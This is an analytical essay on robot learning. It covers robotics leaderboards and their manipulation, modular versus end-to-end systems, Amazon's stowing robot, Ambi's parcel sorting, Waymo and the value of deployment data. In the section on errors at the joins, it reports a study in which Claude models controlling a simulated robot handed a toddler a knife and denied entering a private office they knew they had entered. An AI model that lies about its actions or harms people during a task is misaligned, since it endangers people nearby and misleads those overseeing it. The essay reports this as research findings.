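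In June 2026, the Chinese startup Spirit AI said its model had reached the top of RoboArena (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a leaderboard comparison from the same month, notes that RoboArena's site marked the entry as based on few comparisons.

That month, one of RoboArena's maintainers also announced that they had found signs of manipulation and changed their procedures, in a notice reposted as *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026). Some teams that had volunteered as testers often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which would let them abandon the ones their own models were losing. PhAIL is harder to manipulate this way because one company runs every trial, but everyone has to trust that company.

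RoboChallenge tests every model on the same 30 table-top tasks, such as inserting objects and preparing food, using several one-armed and two-armed robots. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (January 2026) reported that Spirit AI's Spirit v1.5 was the only model to succeed more than half the time, at 50.33 percent. Each model gets ten attempts per task, so this is 151 successes in 300, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 56 percent. The organisers publish videos of the attempts, which an outside group, PRM-as-a-Judge, has rescored with its own software.

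RoboDojo, from a consortium that includes the University of Hong Kong and UC Berkeley, has simulated and real-robot tracks. Rankings on the simulated track depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that GPT-6 Astra briefly led because enough of the 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. The model did badly on precise movements, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

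On 1 December, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a WAM from the Chinese company Manifold AI had taken the lead on RoboDojo's main simulated table, with an average success rate of 36.05 percent. Claude Fable 5.2's 64.9 percent is far higher, so it probably comes from a different RoboDojo table or scoring method.

Real robots do even worse on the hardest RoboDojo tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of them, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That $115 would pay a worker earning $25 an hour for more than four and a half hours.

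Playground, which evaluates robot models for their developers, combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. If model A is rated $d$ points above model B, its odds of outscoring B are $10^{d/400}$ to 1. The leader in November 2026 was rated about 800 points above π0, the best model of October 2024, so its odds of outscoring π0 were about 100 to 1. Playground estimates that these odds have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the two years. If the faster pace lasts another year, Playground expects the best system to finish about nine in ten of those hardest tasks. At the slower pace, it expects about a quarter.

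That range is the more useful forecast. The fast trend depends heavily on two models, released eight days apart, that added 281 points, a fivefold increase in the odds. Progress is clearly quick, but nobody knows whether such jumps will continue every few months.

| Leaderboard | Set-up | What it measures | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhAIL | One company's robot station, blind | Success and speed, next to a person | Best model 71.2%, November 2026 |
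| RoboArena | Volunteers with the same kind of arm | Which of two models does better | Spirit AI claimed first place, June 2026 |
| RoboChallenge | Several robots, 30 fixed tasks | Success in ten attempts per task | Best model 50.3%, January 2026 |
| RoboDojo, real-robot track | Real robots | Tasks fully finished | Best language model one in ten of the hardest, November 2026 |

### What developers could reply

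A developer whose model did badly on PhAIL could fairly object that no customer would use the model as Positronic did. Positronic applied default training recipes and did not search for the best settings for each model. Arkhangelskiy calls this a deliberate constraint, not best practice for real deployment. The models also got no practice on the job, unlike GEN-1, which reached 99 percent on tasks of Generalist's choosing after about an hour of robot data per task. π0.5 had more than two hours of data for each PhAIL object and completed about half the items.

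Developers expect customers to adapt their models. In *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (Runway, 2026), the video company Runway released its robot model with open weights and said partners were already running it on a humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot.

Positronic answers that the leaderboard is open. A developer can tune its own model on the published recordings or any other data and submit it. Companies with private models can still have good reasons not to submit them, since the models may suit different hardware. But as long as the best unreleased models are missing, PhAIL measures what a customer can get from the available models, not the best the field can do.

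The launch test had no site engineering, so its success rate could be lower or higher than a warehouse would get. A warehouse would fix the camera in the best place, choose a gripper to suit its stock and perhaps keep scissors away from the robot, all of which would raise the rate. But a warehouse also gets new products every week, whereas every item in the launch test had appeared in the training data. Ando's argument that a benchmark should test the whole system on its site, and again after the site changes, applies here.

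Positronic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its home page, *We measure how physical AI actually performs*, presents the leaderboard and offers companies the same software for their own robots. Customers are more likely to pay for help if they believe models perform poorly without it. Robotics and Automation News lists a cloud provider, Nebius, and a data company, Toloka, among the first partners, and both gain if developers conclude they need more computing power and data. The published recordings guard well against biased scoring, but not against a biased choice of task.

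PhAIL's launch test compared learned models only with one another and with people, which is its most important gap for the dispute between scaling and engineering. An older contest suggests that a classical system might do well. The contest, which the leaderboard comparison's author ran at Meta, required robots to fetch any named object in a home. About 60 teams entered, and a classical model-based system that used learning only to recognise objects won both in simulation and on a real robot. Positronic could add a conventional picking cell, with suction cups and a motion planner, to its random rotation and time it on the same spoons and batteries.

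## Tests of combined systems

PhAIL's launch test left out conventional picking cells, but roboticists have been testing robots made of separate parts for more than ten years.

### Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge

In May 2015, Amazon held a contest in Seattle that closely resembled the packing arm's job. Each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve named products from the bins of a warehouse shelf without human help. Twenty-six teams competed. About half scored nothing, and together the teams picked 36 correct items. The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of its twelve. Correll and colleagues, who surveyed the teams afterwards, estimated that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16 percent failure rate, while a person can pick about 400 an hour.

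*Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) describes the Berlin team's robot, which gripped items with a suction cup on a vacuum cleaner's tube. Suction works with only a rough estimate of an item's position. The robot moved until it detected contact instead of following an exact planned path, and its arm rode on a wheeled base, which made it easier to reach into the bins. Each choice of hardware simplified the software. The team therefore warned against dividing a robot into fixed modules early, because some of the best solutions involve more than one module.

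They also argued for using what engineers know about a job. For example, Amazon's shelf never changed shape, so the robot could rely on its dimensions. This is good advice for a packing cell, but engineers can't give a robot the dimensions of every kitchen cupboard.

Australia's Cartman, the robot that won the 2017 contest, stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all nine on its list in 27 minutes. That is about 50 items an hour, though the job was somewhat different.

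### OK-Robot in ten homes

Researchers at New York University and Meta published OK-Robot in 2024. They connected existing models for seeing, navigating and grasping, trained nothing new, and tested the system in real homes. One of them, Chris Paxton, now expects data to solve robotics.

A user scans the home with a phone, and vision-language models turn the scan into a map that the robot can search by description. When the user asks for "the blue mug", the robot finds its position on the map. A path planner drives the wheeled robot there, a pretrained network proposes grips, and the robot carries the mug to the place the user named.

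OK-Robot succeeded in 58.5 percent of its pick-and-drop attempts in ten homes, and in about 82 percent in cleaner, uncluttered surroundings. Because its parts were separate, the researchers could also see which one had failed.

| Cause of failure | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| The map led to the wrong object | 9.3% |
| The grasping model proposed a grip that was hard to carry out | 8.0% |
| Trouble with the robot's hardware | 7.5% |
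| All other causes | about 16.7% |

A perfect map would have raised success only to about 68 percent, and removing all three leading causes of failure, to about 83 percent. An engineer working on such a robot knows what to fix next but has to fix many things before it becomes dependable.

OK-Robot couldn't detect a failed step and recover. It also relied on a scan made beforehand, so if somebody had since moved an object, the robot would look for it in the old place.

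### GR00T 2 with a supervisor

NVIDIA paired GR00T 2 with a separate reasoning model that splits a job into stages, checks progress and decides what to do next. GR00T 2 carries out the movements that are hard to program in advance. Starting from scattered parts, the pair assembled a toy aeroplane in 98 of 100 attempts, and a tractor and a Hot Wheels car in 97 each, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. On the same toys, GR00T 2 without the reasoning model succeeded between 71 and 84 times, and a fine-tuned policy alone succeeded between 23 and 69 times. The article doesn't explain how these last two set-ups differ, so the smaller gain, over GR00T 2 without the reasoning model, is safer to rely on.

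Even that is a large gain, cutting failures from 16–29 per hundred attempts to two or three. Simple retries could account for it. A robot that succeeds 71 percent of the time would reach about 97.6 percent with three independent attempts, and one that succeeds 84 percent of the time would reach 97.4 percent with two. The supervisor may therefore have done little more than notice failures and try again. Toy assembly suits retrying because a robot can usually pick up a dropped wheel.

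The pair also plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts, which implies about 99 percent success per cable, and plugged five chargers into sockets in all 20 attempts.

The supervisor can also mark the camera image to show where to grip an object and where to put it. On short tasks that involved moving objects, these marks raised success from 40 to 92 percent on one type of robot arm and from 30 to 70 percent on the two-handed robot Dexter. A mark is more precise than a verbal description such as "the red block on the left", so the information passed between two parts of a system can matter as much as the quality of either part.

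The supervisor slows the robot down. When the robot sorted waste, it waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, Infobae reports. A seven-second wait before each item would lengthen the packing arm's cycle from 12 seconds to 19 and cut its output from 300 items an hour to about 190.

### A classical planner against end-to-end models

Few experiments compare a classical planner with learned skills to a single learned model on the same job. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University, 2026) does this with a simulated robot playing Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one.

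A symbolic planner chose each move from those its written rules allowed, and a learned controller carried it out. With three blocks, this combined system succeeded 95 percent of the time, while the best fine-tuned VLA reached 34 percent. With four blocks, a version that neither had trained on, the combined system succeeded 78 percent of the time and the VLAs never did. Fine-tuning the VLAs also used nearly a hundred times as much energy.

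The shortest solution takes seven moves with three blocks and fifteen with four. If one bad move ended the game, success rates of 95 and 34 percent over seven moves would imply about 99.3 and 86 percent per move. At those per-move rates, the systems would solve the fifteen-move puzzle about 90 and 10 percent of the time. Both did worse than that, but only the VLAs failed almost every time.

Towers of Hanoi suits a planner almost perfectly because its rules are exact and fit in a few lines. Packing an order has some of this structure, since heavy items go in first and every item must end up in the carton, but folding a crumpled shirt has hardly any. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing down the rules helps when a job has them, but weak evidence about other jobs.

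### Agents that build their own skills

Writing such programs for each new job takes engineers' time, which is the main drawback of integration. Language models can now do some of this work.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra learns a job from a few demonstrations without changing any model's weights. The agent splits each demonstration wherever something in the scene changes, such as a drawer opening, and lines up the segments that achieve the same result. From these it writes a "skill block", which specifies the goal, when the block applies, the strategy, how to find the relevant objects, which tools can do the work, a test of success and a few ways to recover. When the robot uses the block, the software calculates grips and movements from the current scene rather than following a stored path.

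The success test can return pass, fail or inconclusive. An inconclusive result lets the robot look again, which should prevent some of the false reports of success that limited the image-based checker in the reliability arithmetic. In one run, the robot picked up a bowl, but the evidence afterwards was too weak for it to go on to placing the bowl, so the agent revised the rest of the plan and finished the job.

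Nie and colleagues contrast this with what they call the retraining tax. If a VLA mishandles one kind of bowl, developers must collect data and retrain the network, then check that nothing else got worse. In a skill block, an engineer can replace the grasp detector without changing any other block.

The system averaged 99.9 percent success on LIBERO's simulated tasks, the same as LaST-R1, the best learned policy in the comparison, so that benchmark is too easy to separate the two approaches. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of those tasks. For each kind of change, the table gives the system's success rate and the highest rate among the other methods, in percent.

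| What changed | *Teach and Grow* | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 96.8 | 90.0 |
| Robot's starting position | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| Lighting | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Layout of objects | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| Background | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Noise in the sensors | 89.9 | 95.6 |

The system averaged 92.4 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for the best single competing model, an adapted version of π0.5. Its lead was largest on reworded instructions, where a large language model should help most. It trailed by more than five points when the camera moved or the images were noisy, which suggests that its planning is stronger than its vision.

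The evidence that the robot improves as it collects skills is thin. In a small two-task test, it failed all six attempts with a library of six blocks and succeeded in four of six with two more blocks learned from demonstrations. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if the new blocks made no difference. A separate study of how the system splits demonstrations used a fixed procedure to split them instead of the language model.

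NVIDIA has tried something similar on physical robots. Coding agents write control software, run it on robot arms, study the logs and camera footage, and keep the versions that work. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports 99 percent success on precise tasks, such as seating a graphics card in its slot, with up to eight attempts at each subtask. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44 percent of them would reach 99 percent within eight. NVIDIA's robots adjust each retry based on the last failure, so their first-attempt success rate could be even lower.

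The preparation time may matter more. A single agent took almost five hours to solve a task, while eight agents working in parallel took about two but used far more computing. If that holds for ordinary jobs, much of the cost of integration would shift from engineers' salaries to computing and a few hours of robot time.

### Language models in charge of a body

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the movement a language model controlled itself, on robots that included a simulated humanoid, an arm and a real four-legged robot. The models mostly failed when they commanded the joints directly, but they completed tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

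*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested such supervision in November 2026 with nine models and a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks, five times each, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

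GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that it had no trouble with the toy piano, abacus and conveyor belt tasks, or with walking through a warehouse. If that means it completed all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it completed 21 of 60 at the other six, or 35 percent.

Many of the failures involved grasping. No model put a single piece of laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the nine models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The balance controller helped with walking, so the models mainly had to choose where the robot should go, but they had no such help with using its hands.

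Another test, Robots' Last Exam, separates planning from moving more cleanly. It includes 16 complete workflows set in places such as cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. In one mode, the model controls free-floating grippers and a camera it can reposition. In the other, it controls a simulated Astribot S1, which has two arms and the limits of a real body. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows with floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the nine models completed any with the simulated robot.

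Fable also completed 46 of 80 separate steps when testers prepared the starting position for each one. If the workflows averaged five such steps and the model succeeded at 57.5 percent of them, the chain formula would give

$$0.575^5 \approx 0.063,$$

or about one completed workflow in 16. Finishing none would then happen by luck about a third of the time. The zero is therefore roughly what the success rate on single steps predicts for a model that rarely recovers from a mistake.

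Better controls can help a great deal without a better model. Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, first with the original controls and then with tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands in one response.

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
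| Average computing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With only ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a difference in success this large about 3 percent of the time. The savings in time and money are harder to dismiss. But $12.72 is still about half an hour's pay at $25 an hour, and a person can stand three bottles upright in a few seconds.

### Cheap checks and replaceable parts

Combined systems gain most of their reliability from detecting faults, which separate parts make easy. A pressure sensor in a suction gripper shows whether it is holding something, and a scale under the carton shows whether the item arrived. In the reliability arithmetic, the vision-language checker's errors limited a ten-step job to a success rate of about 83 percent, however often the robot tried. By the same formula, a sensor that is right 99.9 percent of the time would raise that rate above 99.7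 percent, even with a skill that works only 80 percent of the time.

A pressure sensor can't detect whether the gripper is holding the right shampoo or whether a shirt is neatly folded. Simple sensor checks are therefore most useful for jobs with a simple physical test of success, which are more common in warehouses than in homes.

Separate parts also let engineers improve a robot piece by piece. They could have given OK-Robot a better grasping network without changing its map. This advantage shrinks as retraining gets quicker. GR00T 2, for example, needs only about half an hour of tuning for a new task, though developers still have to check that the tuned model hasn't lost other skills.

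### Errors at the joins

Each connection between modules is also another place where a robot can fail. If a pick depends on four modules that each work 98 percent of the time, and any error ruins it, the pick succeeds about 92 percent of the time. Retrying doesn't help when the error comes from an earlier module. For example, if the map puts the mug in the wrong room, the robot will go to the wrong room again.

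Hand-offs between skills can fail because a skill learns from demonstrations that start in sensible positions, but in a longer job it starts wherever the previous skill left the robot. This partly explains why the household robot with a planner finished only 19 percent of its jobs, when the chain formula predicted 41 percent.

A planner may also reason well about a scene it has misread. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then as controllers of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. But when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

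The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't carry over to real homes. Still, a developer who tested only the planner's text answers would have missed the problem. Classical parts could help, because a navigation module with the office marked off-limits would keep the robot out regardless of the language model's output.

If an assumption in the code is wrong, such as a shelf's dimensions, the robot can miss every time until someone corrects it, whereas a learned policy may handle an unusual shelf worse than a normal one. Households, unlike packing companies, can't send an engineer to measure a new shelf.

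Language models that command robots can also be slow to respond. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on such systems, attributes the delay to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, and predicts that this kind of control will be less reliable than established robot systems for now. A planner can pause between steps while a robot assembles a toy, but not while a glass is slipping from its gripper. Nie and colleagues therefore have the agent make decisions only between subgoals and leave continuous movement to faster software.

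### Whether a planner counts as scaling

Companies that rely heavily on learned models also use planners. According to Epoch AI, Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to decide what needs doing and track progress, and Elon Musk has described the chatbot Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus. If such a robot improves because OpenAI releases a better model, the improvement should be credited to scaling, even though the robot is a combined system.

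Changing one part of a system at a time would show which part caused an improvement. Robocurve kept the model and changed the controls, so the whole improvement came from engineering. The leaderboards instead suggest that better models drive progress. Playground now ranks language models first and second for robot control, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground attributes the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Both are general-purpose models, so robot data can't explain much of this jump, though better tools around the models may explain some of it.

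Although Generalist believes firmly in scaling, it prefers to call GEN-1 a system. The components Generalist describes around the network include new methods for running the network in real time and controls that its engineers tuned for smoothness. Generalist can reuse these components for every task, unlike a recovery routine that an engineer writes for one packing cell. Reusable engineering is compatible with scaling because its cost per job falls as the number of jobs grows. The disagreement is about engineering that someone has to repeat for each new job.

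Coding agents may also narrow that disagreement. If an agent can write, test and repair the software for a new job in a few hours, the integration that engineers now do by hand becomes another way to turn computing power into skill, which is close to what Sutton means by search. The camps already overlap, since Goldberg and NVIDIA's Jim Fan both co-wrote *ASPIRE*, a 2026 paper that Nie and colleagues cite as an example of agents assembling and repairing robot behaviour without retraining a policy.

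Nie and colleagues propose a further step, in which a slow agent would learn an unfamiliar job and its successful runs would train a fast VLA or WAM to do that job alone. The fast model would hand control back to the agent when it was unsure. Goldberg similarly hopes that working robots will supply the data for general-purpose ones. The handover from agent to fast model is so far only a proposal, and its value depends on whether the fast model stays as reliable without the agent's checks.

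## Specialised robots already in production

Some combined systems have been doing paid work for years. Ambi's robots sort parcels, Amazon's fill warehouse shelves and Waymo's drive passengers. Each company's robots do a single kind of job, but the objects or streets they deal with keep changing, like the items in the packing arm's bin. Their records are the strongest evidence for Goldberg's engineering route, because they cover far more attempts than any laboratory test and come from work for customers.

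### Parcel sorting at Ambi

An AmbiSort machine picks up boxes, flat parcels and plastic bags with suction cups and puts each one in the right mail sack. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels over 22 machine-years of running time, or about 520 parcels per machine-hour. Goldberg says a machine drops a parcel a few times an hour and a person helps out. If "a few" means three, the success rate is roughly 99.4 percent. The packing station at 99 percent also fails three times an hour, so one person could look after several machines.

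Ambi trained its first grasping networks in simulation, so it got its machines working without waiting for real data. Simulation works better for suction on parcels than for fingers gripping a crisp packet. Goldberg lists inverse kinematics, motion planning and digital signal processing among the classical parts of the system. The learned parts estimate the shape of the pile from two camera images and predict where a suction cup will hold.

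In January 2025 the company announced PRIME-1, a foundation model for these learned parts. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg explain in *PRIME-1* that the network first trained on 10 million pairs of images from working robots, learning to reconstruct one camera's view from the other's. Doing this well requires it to represent the scene's three-dimensional shape. Ambi then fine-tuned it on each of the two jobs. Compared with the company's previous best model, error fell by 19 percent in estimating depth and by 16 percent in predicting whether a grip would succeed.

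PRIME-1 improved two modules, and the rest of the machine stayed the same. Both gains are reductions in offline error, and Ambi didn't report how many fewer parcels its robots dropped as a result.

### Amazon's stowing robot

Amazon stores goods in fabric pods, four-sided bookcases that mobile robots carry around the warehouse. People put items into them more than 14 billion times a year. The pods' bins are crowded and have elastic bands across their openings, and one warehouse can hold more than a million different products. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this job as part of the system Amazon calls Vulcan. By June 2025, the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*).

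When a pod arrives, neural networks estimate the outline and depth of each item behind the bands. Hand-written rules then estimate how much room the robot could make in each bin, and a planner matches one of up to 32 waiting items to a bin. One arm pulls the bands aside with a hook. Another slides in a thin aluminium plank, pushes the stored items together until its force sensors show enough room, and feeds in the new item with small conveyor belts in its gripper. Engineers wrote the routines for all these movements.

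A person makes room by pushing the other items aside with the new one. Here the plank pushes them instead, so the new item rarely rubs against the others and gets damaged. As with the suction cup on the robot that won Amazon's 2015 contest, the hardware removed a problem that software would otherwise have had to solve.

Observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts. The table converts the share of attempts with each result to an hourly number, using the robots' average speed of 224 items an hour.

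| Result | Share of attempts | Number per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 224 | – |
| Item didn't fit and stayed in the gripper | 9.3% | 24 | Under 20 seconds of robot time |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% | 10 | A person has to pick it up |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | 2 | Usually a person's attention |
| Damage | 0.2% | 0.6 | Stock |

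The robot's 86 percent success rate is low by the standards of warehouse picking, but about two-thirds of the failures only caused delays. In those cases, the robot detects that the item hasn't gone in, takes it back and tries another bin later. The robot was about 8 percent slower than people on the same floor, who averaged 243 items an hour.

The comparison of speeds leaves out the people who help the robots. One worker checks incoming items, removes those the robots can't handle, such as liquids, and feeds three robots. Together, the robots stow about 670 items an hour and cause about 38 drops and other defects. If each defect takes two minutes to fix, the three robots need about two and a quarter workers in total and stow roughly 300 items per worker-hour, compared with 243 by hand. If each takes 30 seconds, they stow about 510 per worker-hour. Hudson and colleagues say that further growth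 depends disproportionately on reducing defects.

The failures had several causes. The hook failed to clear the bands completely on 4.8 percent of stows, which caused 19 percent of the drops. Many of the damaged items were books whose pages caught on a neighbouring object and folded back. The gripper also squeezed every item with the same force, which crushed some light boxes. An engineer can fix this by adjusting the force to the item's weight. It is harder to stop a soft toy in a plastic bag from bending over the edge of the bin and sliding out, because the toy gives way and so the force sensors register little.

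Amazon also tested how much learning improved the planner. In one robot cell, it randomly assigned arriving pods either to the existing rules or to a model trained on past attempts to predict which stows would succeed. The learned model raised output from about 308 to 326 items an hour. The gain is modest, but the random assignment makes it unusually good evidence that data from working robots improves their performance.

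### Waymo's mixture of learning and engineering

Waymo, a longer-running example of a specialised robot, began in 2009 as a Google project with many separate models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise when a light turned green. It has since merged them into a few large ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's experience is evidence against Goldberg's argument for modules, which is that engineers can repair them one at a time.

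Waymo trains all the main parts of its current driving system together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one part that quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this model can prompt the car to take another route even though the lane is clear. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's cars, like Tesla's, therefore run on a foundation model trained end to end.

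Waymo has kept some engineering around that model. The model must produce an explicit description of objects and lanes as well as a path. A separate system in the car then checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. The cars also carry detailed maps. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gives no figures for the comparison, and Axios notes that strict safety standards favour a company with a long head start.

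A similar check would be harder to build for the packing arm. Traffic laws and the physics of braking give a driving checker firm rules to apply. An arm's checker could limit force and keep the gripper away from the bin wall, but there is no firm rule for how much a bag of crisps may crumple.

Waymo took six years to reach its first fully driverless ride on public roads, in 2015, and five years later announced that it was opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). Growth has since been much faster. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The fleet has about 4,000 vehicles, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (UA.News, *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles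 of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Ambi started in 2018 and was sorting customers' parcels by about 2021, while Waymo took eleven years from start to public service. Much of the difference is probably because a dropped parcel seldom hurts anyone. Waymo's timeline is therefore a pessimistic guide for warehouse robots, but a more realistic one for robots that would work around children or carry hot pans.

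### Remote help

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but don't drive them. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way around it, it sends a request, and a person answers a question or suggests a path. The car can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles and 34 rides per agent-hour.

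These numbers put a loose upper limit on how often the cars get help. Together, the cars drive about 24,000 miles each hour. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or about one every three miles. The true rate may be far lower. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies, but it didn't give the rate.

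*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven self-driving vehicle companies the office asked refused to say how often remote staff intervene. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information, even though the car can reject bad advice. A company that runs packing arms with remote helpers would need to count the helpers' mistakes as well as the robots'.

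### What a production record measures

Production records are the only practical evidence about rare harm, because no laboratory could run enough trials to measure it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over the first 127 million of those miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo calculated the comparison itself, though it publishes the data.

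Long-term operation also reveals inefficiencies that testing the robot alone would miss. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its highest monthly total there, but Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Even a very reliable packing arm could similarly spend half its day waiting for cartons.

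Companies that run robots in production can also measure the true intervention rate, including jams and products that nobody tested, but the public sees only what they release. Amazon's count is the most useful of the three because it covers every attempt in a batch and separates failures by severity. Goldberg's "a few times an hour" is too vague to show whether Ambi's robots are improving.

These records provide very little evidence about generality. Ambi's machines handle only parcels, a worker takes out the items Amazon's robot can't handle, and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. Such limits are part of good engineering, but they mean that a 99.4 percent success rate on parcels is no guide to how the same machine would do with loose groceries. Nobody has published a test of a robot foundation model in the same cell, so the records don't show that the engineering route beats a learned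 policy on these jobs. They do show that it was good enough to sell some years earlier.

### Data for the same job

Goldberg's data flywheel depends on two claims, that a working robot's data improves its performance at its own job and that the data helps it learn other jobs. The evidence for the first is good. Besides Amazon's randomised test, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study of 500,000 hours of driving by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, found that performance improved as a power law in computing power. Performance also improved in closed-loop tests, in which the model's driving affects the situations it faces next. Ambi Robotics says it releases updated models, trained on newer data, about once a month.

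More data alone will not sustain the loop, however. Satish and colleagues used only about a tenth of Ambi's suitable recordings for PRIME-1, citing limits on cost and computing power. Extra robots would have added to the recordings that Ambi already could not train on.

Each update also has to work on the customer's floor, as panellists from robotics companies said in Stanford Robotics Center's *From Foundation Models to Working Robots*. A model that scores better can still be a worse product if it slows the line or disrupts a workflow the customer built around the old model.

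### From sorting to stacking

AmbiStack, which Ambi announced in January 2025, lifts boxes from a conveyor with a vacuum gripper on an overhead frame and stacks them on pallets or in containers. Goldberg presents stacking as a skill that the sorting data made possible, which makes AmbiStack a useful test of whether data from one job helps with another.

The company's account supports only part of that. Ambi Robotics (2025) says that AmbiStack's vision system builds on more than 200,000 hours of sorting data, but that the system that plans the stack learned in simulation so that Ambi would not have to collect real data for it. Co-founder Jeff Mahler explains in a report carried by Ambi Robotics that the training rewards a stack that stays up until the end and fills the space densely. The simulator models friction, stability and how much weight a box can bear before it is crushed.

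Finding the edges of a box is much the same problem on a conveyor as in a pile, so the sorting data carried over to stacking. But the data had few examples of deciding where to put a box, because the robots had spent four years dropping parcels into sacks. Ambi has not published a comparison with a stacking robot trained without the sorting data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

In PRIME-1, Satish and colleagues found that pretraining on public image datasets instead of Ambi's own recordings raised the error in estimating depth by 23 percent. They take this as a reason to collect data from the job itself. The result also suggests that Ambi's parcel images would be less useful than kitchen images for training a kitchen robot, though the public datasets may have done worse partly because they are smaller.

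### The case that deployment data is worth less than it seems

Chris Paxton argues the opposite in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* A robot needs a success rate between 97 and 99.9 percent to be useful, and the easiest way to get there is to restrict the job. The robot then seldom encounters anything new and seldom fails, so it records few of the mistakes that would be most useful for training.

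To show how much a general-purpose robot would have to cover, he counts the numbers needed to describe a scene. A two-armed robot on wheels needs 18, and each object adds six for its position and orientation. With ten possible values for each number, a scene with $N$ objects has

$$10^{18+6N}$$

possible states, which is $10^{24}$ for one object and $10^{48}$ for five. This is a reason to value variety, but it doesn't count against deployment data in particular. No other source could cover those states either, and a network that generalises doesn't need an example of each.

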